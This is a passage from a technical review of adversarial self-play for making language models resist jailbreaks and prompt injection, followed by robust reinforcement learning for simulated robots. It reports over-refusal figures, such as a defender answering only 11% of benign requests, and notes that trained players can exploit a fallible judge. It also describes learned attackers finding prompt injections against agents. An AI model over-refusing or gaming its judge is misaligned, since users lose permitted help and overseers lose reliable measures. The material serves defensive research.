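The attacker receives a penalty of about 0.3 for making a text 20 times as probable as before. This penalty keeps attacks close to ordinary readable language, so the defender gets little training against the seemingly nonsensical strings that some automatic attacks use.

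### The defender that refuses everything

A defender can be perfectly safe by refusing every request, much as a robot that never moves is hard to trip. To prevent this, Self-RedTeam starts half its games from benign seeds, and the attacker tries to make some of these look suspicious. The defender earns one reward if its reply is harmless and another if it refuses a harmful request or answers a benign one. It loses the same amounts otherwise, and the attacker's game reward is the exact opposite. If each part is worth 1, the defender's rewards are:

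| Defender's policy | Harmful request | Benign request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Comply with everything | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Refuse only harmful requests | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without the benign requests, the defender would earn the maximum by refusing everything. Even with benign requests included, the rewards favour caution. If a request has probability p of being harmful, refusing earns 2p on average and complying earns 2 − 4p, so the defender does better to refuse once p exceeds one third.

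Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium the judge would rate every reply safe. If some prompt produced an unsafe reply, the attacker could use that prompt every time, and the defender would score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so the pair could not be in equilibrium. The proof doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, or that replies the judge rates safe really are safe. Their extension of the proof to the game they actually train also has a gap. It forbids the defender to refuse benign requests, which rules out the always-refusing policy that the proof depends on, so it would need a different policy that is safe on every prompt.

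*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses exactly opposed (zero-sum) rewards, to stop both players' scores from rising together. Paulus and colleagues object that a zero-sum attacker has too easy a task. Their defender should answer benign requests and *deflect* harmful ones, which means offering safe, related information instead of a flat refusal. A zero-sum attacker could win just by making the defender produce nonsense, which is neither an answer nor a deflection. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and the attacker has to make harmful requests look benign or benign ones look harmful.

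The two methods also differ in whether the attacker and defender share a network. Self-RedTeam trains one model in both roles, which saves memory. Paulus and colleagues use two models because they think a model that writes harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender.

Over-refusal is also a problem in practice. Paulus and colleagues tested LifelongSA, an earlier method that alternates between training an attacker and training a defender. Its defender complied with 1.3% of the disguised harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, but answered only 11.2% of benign requests written to resemble jailbreaks. AdvGame's defender, built on a similar model, complied with 7.4% of the harmful requests and answered 69.9% of the benign ones. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless researchers also report how often the model answers benign requests.

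### Rewards from a fallible judge

Deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement, unlike measuring how fast a simulated robot runs. The judge is usually also a language model, and the attacker and defender can learn to exploit its mistakes instead of getting better at attacking and defending.

Paulus and colleagues ask their judge which of two replies is better, because language models compare replies more reliably than they score them. When the judge scored each reply separately, training rewards were higher, but attacks on HarmBench succeeded 14.1% of the time instead of 4.7%. A smaller judge also produced higher rewards, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of the same problem.

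Liu and colleagues checked whether Self-RedTeam's gains depended on its judge, WildGuard. They trained another defender with a newer judge, and it did better on 8 of 11 safety measures, including some that WildGuard scored. The original defenders also showed gains when other models judged the results. This is good evidence that the gains were not specific to one judge, though different judges may make the same mistakes.

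To detect leaks, ARLAS uses a program instead of a judge. The program checks whether the agent's output contains any of the private data the agent was given to protect. Persuasive writing can't fool this check, but the check would miss private data that had been altered, and it would not work for harms that have no fixed wording.

### Whether the attacker needs to learn

Liu and colleagues trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, they compared self-play with training only the defender. They also trained both versions to imitate the original model's ordinary replies. On WildJailbreak, another set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 74% of the time against the original model, 51% after defender-only training and 37% after self-play. After self-play, the model answered 97% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from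 99%, and its score for general helpfulness rose slightly. Without the imitation training, that score fell from 37 to 21.

The defender-only model seems to have trained on seed requests that no attacker had rewritten, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a *learning* attacker from the benefit of seeing disguised requests at all. After self-play, attacks that unfolded over several messages still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

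AdvGame includes a better test, in which Paulus and colleagues trained one defender against an attacker that had learned only to produce rewrites in the right format, not to make them more effective. They also removed two other parts of the method, one at a time: the comparison of replies and the running average of each network's recent weights. The method writes its training texts with this average, which smooths out sudden changes. The table shows attack success on Qwen2.5-7B, including results for DAN, a third test set.

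| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Learning attacker, separate scores | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Learning attacker, no averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and made almost no difference on HarmBench. Most of the improvement over the original model did not depend on training the attacker. Replacing the comparisons with separate scores, or removing the averaging, worsened the results more than keeping the attacker fixed did.

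Paulus and colleagues then compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam under attacks aimed at each defender after training. PAIR is an automatic attack that keeps rewording a request, and GCG searches for character strings that are often unreadable. Arena-Hard measures general helpfulness, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Training | PAIR succeeds | GCG succeeds | Benign lookalikes answered | Arena-Hard |
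|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.0% | 61.6% | 100.0% | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 23.4% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 7.2% | 25.3% | 94.4% | 61.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | None | 42.5% | 42.8% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 25.3% | 72.8% | 13.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | AdvGame | 9.1% | 24.4% | 69.9% | 41.0 |

AdvGame was much stronger against readable attacks but had no clear advantage against GCG, which is consistent with its attacker having written readable text. On Llama, it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weak attacker that rarely produced convincing examples of such requests. They trained the Llama version of Self-RedTeam themselves, and it may be weaker than the original. Liu and colleagues report that the original answered 93.6% of such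 harmless requests, though the two papers used different judges.

The ARLAS experiments also favour a learning attacker, by a smaller margin. Wang and colleagues first trained Gemma 3 12B to imitate a larger model's successful games, then trained it against every earlier version of the attacker to prevent cycling. The strongest attacker succeeded in 55% of games against the original model, 41% against an agent trained against only the latest attacker in each round, 39% against one trained on injections from an evolutionary search, and 34% against the ARLAS agent. When there was no attack, the ARLAS agent completed 56% of tasks, compared with 38% for the original model. Imitation alone reached 59%, so adversarial training improved safety but not task completion.

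### Keeping both players useful

An attacker that trains against a frozen defender tends to repeat whatever works. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 86% of such an attacker's prompts used the same tactic, while no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play. Training both sides doesn't always prevent this. *DACE* (2026) describes attackers that settle on a few successful strategies and defenders that forget earlier attacks. To counter both problems, it rewards the attacker for variety and brings old attacks back into the defender's training. It builds on *MAGIC* (2026), which freezes each player in turn and uses equal shares of harmful and benign requests.

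The defender can also become too strong too soon, which leaves the attacker with few successes to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) therefore gives the attacker a head start by training it on a graded series of tasks. With robots, the usual danger is instead that the adversary overwhelms the protagonist.

*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) extends the game to six kinds of attack on agents that use tools. The attacker can write the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results. The defender's reward combines safety with usefulness, and the attacker receives the negative of the defender's average reward. The attacker can therefore gain by making the agent useless as well as by making it unsafe.

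### What developers report

AI companies have started to use learned attackers on their own products, but most of the evidence about the results comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against its browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would reason and act. The attacker can revise the text several times before committing to it. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI expects its own attacker to have an advantage over them.

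OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the discovered attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company gave no success rates from before and after this training. It considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

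OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger effort in which an attacker and a varied group of defenders learn at the same time. The attacker earns reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and completing their tasks. Each scenario limits the attacker to controlling specific text, such as an email or part of a file. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found working injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in one test, compared with 13% for human testers.

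OpenAI trained GPT-Red against separate defender models in that game, then used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6, so the released model learned from a fixed attacker. The company had used earlier attackers in the same way for each main model since GPT-5.3, which amounts to a slow form of alternating training across releases. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and has lost none of its ordinary abilities. That failure rate measures resistance to an attacker the model trained against. KataGo also learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, but then lost to new ones.

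*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports less favourable figures, apparently from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. On a different benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 2.0% against Anthropic's Opus 5. These results suggest that the large gain against GPT-Red carried over poorly to other attacks. They don't contradict OpenAI's results, because the attacks were different and GPT-5.5 had also been trained against an earlier learned attacker. The benchmark may also favour Anthropic's models.

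Anthropic's training is partly similar. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that the company shows its Claude models injections in simulated web pages and rewards them for recognizing and refusing the instructions. Anthropic reports a success rate of about 1% against Claude Opus 4.5 for an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment, and says this is still a meaningful risk. An attacker can adapt without being trained, by trying many texts and keeping the best, so this result is not evidence for training against a *learned* opponent. OpenAI reports using its latest internal attackers to check the defences of GPT-6 Astra, another of its models, against jailbreaks.

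## How robustness is measured, and what a learned adversary adds

GPT-5.6 Sol's very different results on two prompt-injection tests show that a robustness score depends on the test as much as on the agent. For simulated robots, researchers use four main measures:

- The *nominal return* is what the finished policy earns when nothing disturbs it.
- The *return under changed physics* comes from running the policy in simulators with other masses or friction. *RRLS* divides each range into evenly spaced values, tests every combination and reports both the average and the lowest return.
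- The *return under a new adversary* comes from freezing the policy and training an opponent against it, as Littman did with his soccer champions.
- The *worst return over many adversaries* comes from repeating that attack with many different training settings and keeping the lowest result.

Some researchers also report how a policy does against the adversary it trained with, but this is a poor measure of robustness. In *RRLS*, HalfCheetah policies trained with Tessler and colleagues' mixture of actions kept a return of 10,990 against their own adversaries, while RARL policies scored −74 against theirs. Yet the RARL policies did better under the worst change of physics. The two adversaries had different powers, so returns against them can't be used to rank the policies.

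A policy can also get a high return while causing damage. In a test by Chen and colleagues, two policies for opening a drawer with a simulated robot arm each scored 99.6%. The policy trained with randomly varied physics exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode, while the other, trained by a method that penalizes such violations, exceeded it in 16% of episodes.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

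Write J(μ, ν) for the return of policy μ when adversary ν attacks it. The worst-case return is the minimum of J(μ, ν) over every adversary within the budget. Any attacker that researchers actually train is one of those adversaries, so

worst-case return ≤ J(μ, trained attacker).

Suppose a walking policy earns 5,000 when nothing disturbs it, 4,000 against a badly tuned attacker that learns too slowly, and 1,000 against a well-tuned one. The policy is the same in every test, and the well-tuned attacker only lowers the upper bound on its worst-case return. The true minimum is unknown and might be 900 or −200. A second policy that earns only 3,000 against the badly tuned attacker might still be more robust than the first.

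In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained a Walker2d policy against PA-AD, one of the learned observation attackers. The policy earned a reward of 5,781 without an attack and 4,701 against the best attackers that used reinforcement learning to choose false observations directly. Its reward fell to 3,737 against PA-AD and 1,624 against robust Sarsa, so testing it only against the direct attackers would have made it look more robust than it was.

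### Tuning 2,328 attackers

An attacker has its own training settings, such as its networks' learning rates. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences, then listed the combinations that produced the strongest 5% of attackers for each defence. The lists had little overlap. An attacker tuned against one defence may therefore be weak against another, which would make the second defence look better than it is.

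Earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200 learned attackers. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 for each defence on each task: 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 that chose observations directly and 432 that used robust Sarsa. They trained 776 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, so the total somewhat overstates the variety.

A rare weakness is easy to miss with too few attackers. If only 2% of settings produce an attacker that finds a certain weakness, there is a 55% chance that 30 attackers with randomly chosen settings will all miss it. With 200 attackers, the chance falls to about 2%.

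In their companion paper on regularization, Andam and colleagues report that the search took 1,382 processor-hours for one defence on one task, although training a defended policy took only two or three hours. In the first paper, they also tried a smaller search, drawing up to 56 random settings for robust Sarsa instead of working through all 144. The random search got closer to the strongest attack as it tried more settings, but never matched it.

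Researchers also have to decide how to combine thousands of results. Suppose policy A scores 4,500 against 98 attackers and 0 against two others, while policy B scores 4,000 against all 100. A has the higher average, 4,410, but a determined opponent would use one of the two attackers that beat it. CVaR is the average over the worst share of results, and researchers control how much those two attackers count by choosing the share. A averages 3,600 over its worst ten results, which puts it behind B, but 4,320 over its worst 50, which puts it ahead.

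The same reversal occurs in the real results. On Walker2d, Andam and colleagues' new defence beat the older smoothness penalty when they averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but lost to it when they averaged over larger shares, up to 10%.

Their own scores can also hide failures. Each attack's score is the *interquartile mean* over 1,000 episodes, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. A robot that falls in a fifth of its episodes can therefore score almost the same as one that never falls.

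### Estimating an attack from ordinary episodes

The new defence, Advis, uses episodes without attacks to estimate how well a policy would perform under attack. It relies on *importance sampling*, which reweights old experience to represent a different policy.

Suppose a policy takes a good action 80% of the time, which earns 10, and a bad one 20% of the time, which earns 0. The worst permitted false observation would change the probabilities to 60% and 40%. In ten recorded episodes, the policy took the good action eight times. The algorithm gives each of those episodes a weight of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and each of the other two a weight of 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. The estimated return is

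(8 × 0.75 × 10 + 2 × 2 × 0) / 10 = 6,

which is exactly what the policy would earn under that attack.

To find the attacked probabilities for a robot, the algorithm first computes an interval that contains every motor command the network could output for a permitted observation. If a recorded action turned out better than usual, the algorithm picks the output in the interval that makes the action least probable. If the action turned out worse than usual, it picks the output that makes the action most probable. The weight of an episode is then the product, over its steps, of

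(probability under attack) / (probability when the episode was recorded).

Training adds a term to PPO's objective that raises the estimated return under attack or narrows its gap to the normal return.

A product of a thousand ratios can easily end up close to zero or extremely large, so Andam and colleagues use short stretches of each episode, divide by the sum of the weights and raise the attack budget gradually over the first three quarters of training. The estimate is still a training signal, not a measurement. The algorithm picks the least favourable output separately for each recorded action, so a single attack might not be able to produce all of them.

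### Random physics and smooth policies

Advis needs no learned adversary, and neither do two older and simpler methods.

*Domain randomization* draws new physical settings at random for each episode, and the policy learns to maximize its average return over the draws. An adversary instead looks for the worst case and, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), can choose a new disturbance at every step.

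If a robot falls only after a particular sequence of pushes, random testing will rarely find that sequence, but an adversary can learn it. For example, a sequence of five pushes, each in the right one of eight directions, would occur by chance once in 32,768 attempts on average. A test on a four-legged robot in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) is consistent with this. The policy had trained with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood larger pushes than a policy without that training, but learned attacks still made the robot fall.

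Some methods fall between the two. Active domain randomization, which the same survey describes, learns which physical settings to draw, favouring those in which the agent behaves differently from usual. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the random draws and makes the critic pessimistic by using an *expectile*, an average that gives outcomes below it more weight than outcomes above it. If returns of 0 and 10 are equally likely, the ordinary average is 5, while the expectile with a pessimism setting of 0.2 is 2.

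*Smoothness regularization* is the penalty from Zhang and colleagues' work on false observations. Training minimizes

ordinary loss + κ × average over states s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)) ],

where B(s) contains the permitted false observations, D measures how much the policy's action probabilities change and κ sets the weight of the penalty. For a motor whose commands vary randomly around a mean with a standard deviation of 0.2, D is (change in the mean)² / (2 × 0.2²). If a false observation can move the mean from 0.5 to 0.6, D is 0.125. If it can move the mean to 0.9, D is 2. The penalty therefore falls mainly on large jumps.

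### False observations: the adversary against the penalty

The next table combines results from the two papers by Andam and colleagues. Every policy used the same small network and trained with PPO for two million steps. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any of the 2,328 attackers. Training times are for HalfCheetah, on which ordinary PPO took 1.2 hours.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Hours |
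|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 2.2 |
| Learned adversary, direct | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 2.5 |
| Learned adversary, PA-AD | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 4.6 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 2.5 |
| WocaR-RL with penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 | 2.8 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 0.9 |
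| Penalty with adjustable weight | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 2.5 |

Both kinds of adversarial training did worse than the plain penalty on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The PA-AD version did clearly better than the penalty on Walker2d but took twice as long to train. If anything, the comparison favors adversarial training, because the adversaries gather additional episodes beyond the protagonist's two million steps.

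The published methods also ranked in an unexpected order under the search. WocaR-RL, a 2022 method whose extra critic estimates returns under attack, came last on all three tasks in the Advis paper, behind the 2020 penalty. Earlier work had combined WocaR-RL with that penalty, but Andam and colleagues removed the penalty to test each idea separately. When they restored it in the companion paper, the worst return on HalfCheetah rose from −89 to 4,397. The low ranking is therefore weak evidence about WocaR-RL as earlier work used it.

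In the companion paper, Andam and colleagues offer an explanation for this. They prove upper bounds on how much return an attack can remove, and the penalty appears in the bound for every method they consider. They then adjust the penalty's weight during training, raising it when the estimated loss exceeds a limit, set as a share of the return, and lowering it otherwise. A stricter limit didn't always help. One version kept a return of 4,680 against robust Sarsa on HalfCheetah with a limit of 20%, but 888 with a limit of 10%.

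Advis had the best worst-case return on every task in its own paper, but it loses that lead on HalfCheetah and Walker2d once the penalty is added to the older methods. It may also have benefited from a wider search, since the listed options allow 135 combinations of settings for Advis and at most 72 for the penalty, and Andam and colleagues chose the final policies using the same attackers that produced the reported scores. Advis's speed advantage is also smaller than it looks, because training took 1.7 hours with batches about as large as the other methods'.

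Neither paper tests a learned adversary together with the penalty. A designer would most want this comparison, because the penalty requires little computation and improved nearly everything the researchers added it to.

### Changed physics: the adversary against random draws

*RRLS* has the cleaner comparison for changed physics. It trained five methods built on TD3, each for five million steps with ten seeds, and varied three physical properties of each robot. Scores are averages over five robots, where 0 is the return of plain TD3 and 1 is the return of M2TD3. M2TD3's adversary sets the masses and friction directly, within the same ranges as the test.

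| Training | Lowest return | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, no protection | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Mixture of actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

A learned adversary is the better choice here if the designer cares about performance in the worst simulator and the adversary controls the properties that will vary. Domain randomization is better for average performance. RARL and the action adversary did worse than domain randomization on both measures.

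Results vary widely between runs, especially for a humanoid that has to stand up, but excluding it doesn't change the order of the worst-case scores. RARL's learning curve on Walker settled only toward the end of training, so RARL might have done better with longer training.

The text of *RRLS* lists three robots on which RARL beat domain randomization in the worst case, but its table of scores shows RARL ahead only on Ant and the humanoid. If the table is right, *RRLS* matches *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* in finding that domain randomization does better on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the two studies differ only on Ant.

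Broader benchmarks compare more methods under less controlled conditions. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer more than sixty tasks and report significant deficiencies in both standard and robust algorithms. Chen and colleagues found that robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones on a normalized scale under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. When they combined several disturbances, the two best methods they tested scored less than half of what they had scored without disturbances. Each method used its own training budget and base algorithm, so the results can't show whether an adversary is worth the extra training it requires.

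### When the test resembles the training

Many tests favour the method that trained on the same kind of disturbance. On Hopper, a policy trained against a direct observation attacker scored 1,452 against new attackers of that kind, compared with 1,129 for a policy trained with the smoothness penalty. Against the robust Sarsa attack, however, it scored only 869, compared with 1,363 for the penalty. The policies that Schott and colleagues trained against a constant size of attack had a similar limitation. The action adversary may have scored poorly in *RRLS* for the same reason, since the test changed masses and friction but not the motor commands.

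Training a policy against one kind of disturbance sometimes makes it robust to others. Chen and colleagues found that SAC with domain randomization did best under changed physics, as expected, but also when commands reached the motors late. A policy trained against false observations, with the penalty and a memory added, did best under both altered observations and altered actions.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports a similarly surprising result for language models that use software tools. Training on varied disturbances reduced the accuracy lost to runtime errors by 8.4 percentage points, or about 27%, even though the training contained no such errors. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned to keep retrying.

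A fair comparison would therefore include at least one disturbance that none of the methods used in training. The Unitree G1 trials came close, because the real slopes, stairs and gravel differed from anything in the simulator. In those trials, training against a learned adversary worked clearly better than domain randomization.

### What a certified bound can guarantee

An attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the result it achieves, and a *certified bound* is a proof that the worst case is no worse than some limit. *Convex relaxation*, the technique behind the intervals in Advis, replaces each step of a network's calculation with simpler limits that are guaranteed to contain the true values. This gives an interval for each motor command that holds for every permitted observation, even if no one has found the most harmful one.

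The interval may be much wider than necessary. When Andam and colleagues estimated the smoothness penalty by searching for the most harmful observation, they got far smaller values than convex relaxation gave. The true value lies between the two. They also found an error in the original penalty's search code that left the search with almost no random noise early in training. Later projects had copied this error.

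A guarantee about single commands is also a long way from one about the return. Andam and colleagues prove that an attack lowers the return by at most

[ 2 × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² ] × D,

where γ is the discount factor and D is the average distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the number in brackets is 20,000. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can remove more than 200 anyway, and the bound adds nothing unless D is below 0.01.

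D must be at most 0.001 to guarantee a loss of no more than 20. The mean command to one motor could then move by only about 0.0005, on a scale from −1 to 1, if the motor's commands have a standard deviation of 0.2. Few useful walking policies are likely to be that insensitive to their sensors. Even the policies trained with the adjustable penalty have no proven guarantee on their return, because Andam and colleagues dropped some terms of the bound and estimated others from recorded episodes to make training practical.

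These calculations used networks with two layers of 64 units, and bounding the outputs took about a quarter of the training time for the smoothness penalty. The intervals cover only false observations within the stated budget, not physical changes such as a heavier torso or a slippery floor. Certificates can be stronger in favourable cases. In the games Zhang and colleagues checked, no permitted attack could change their Pong agent's actions.
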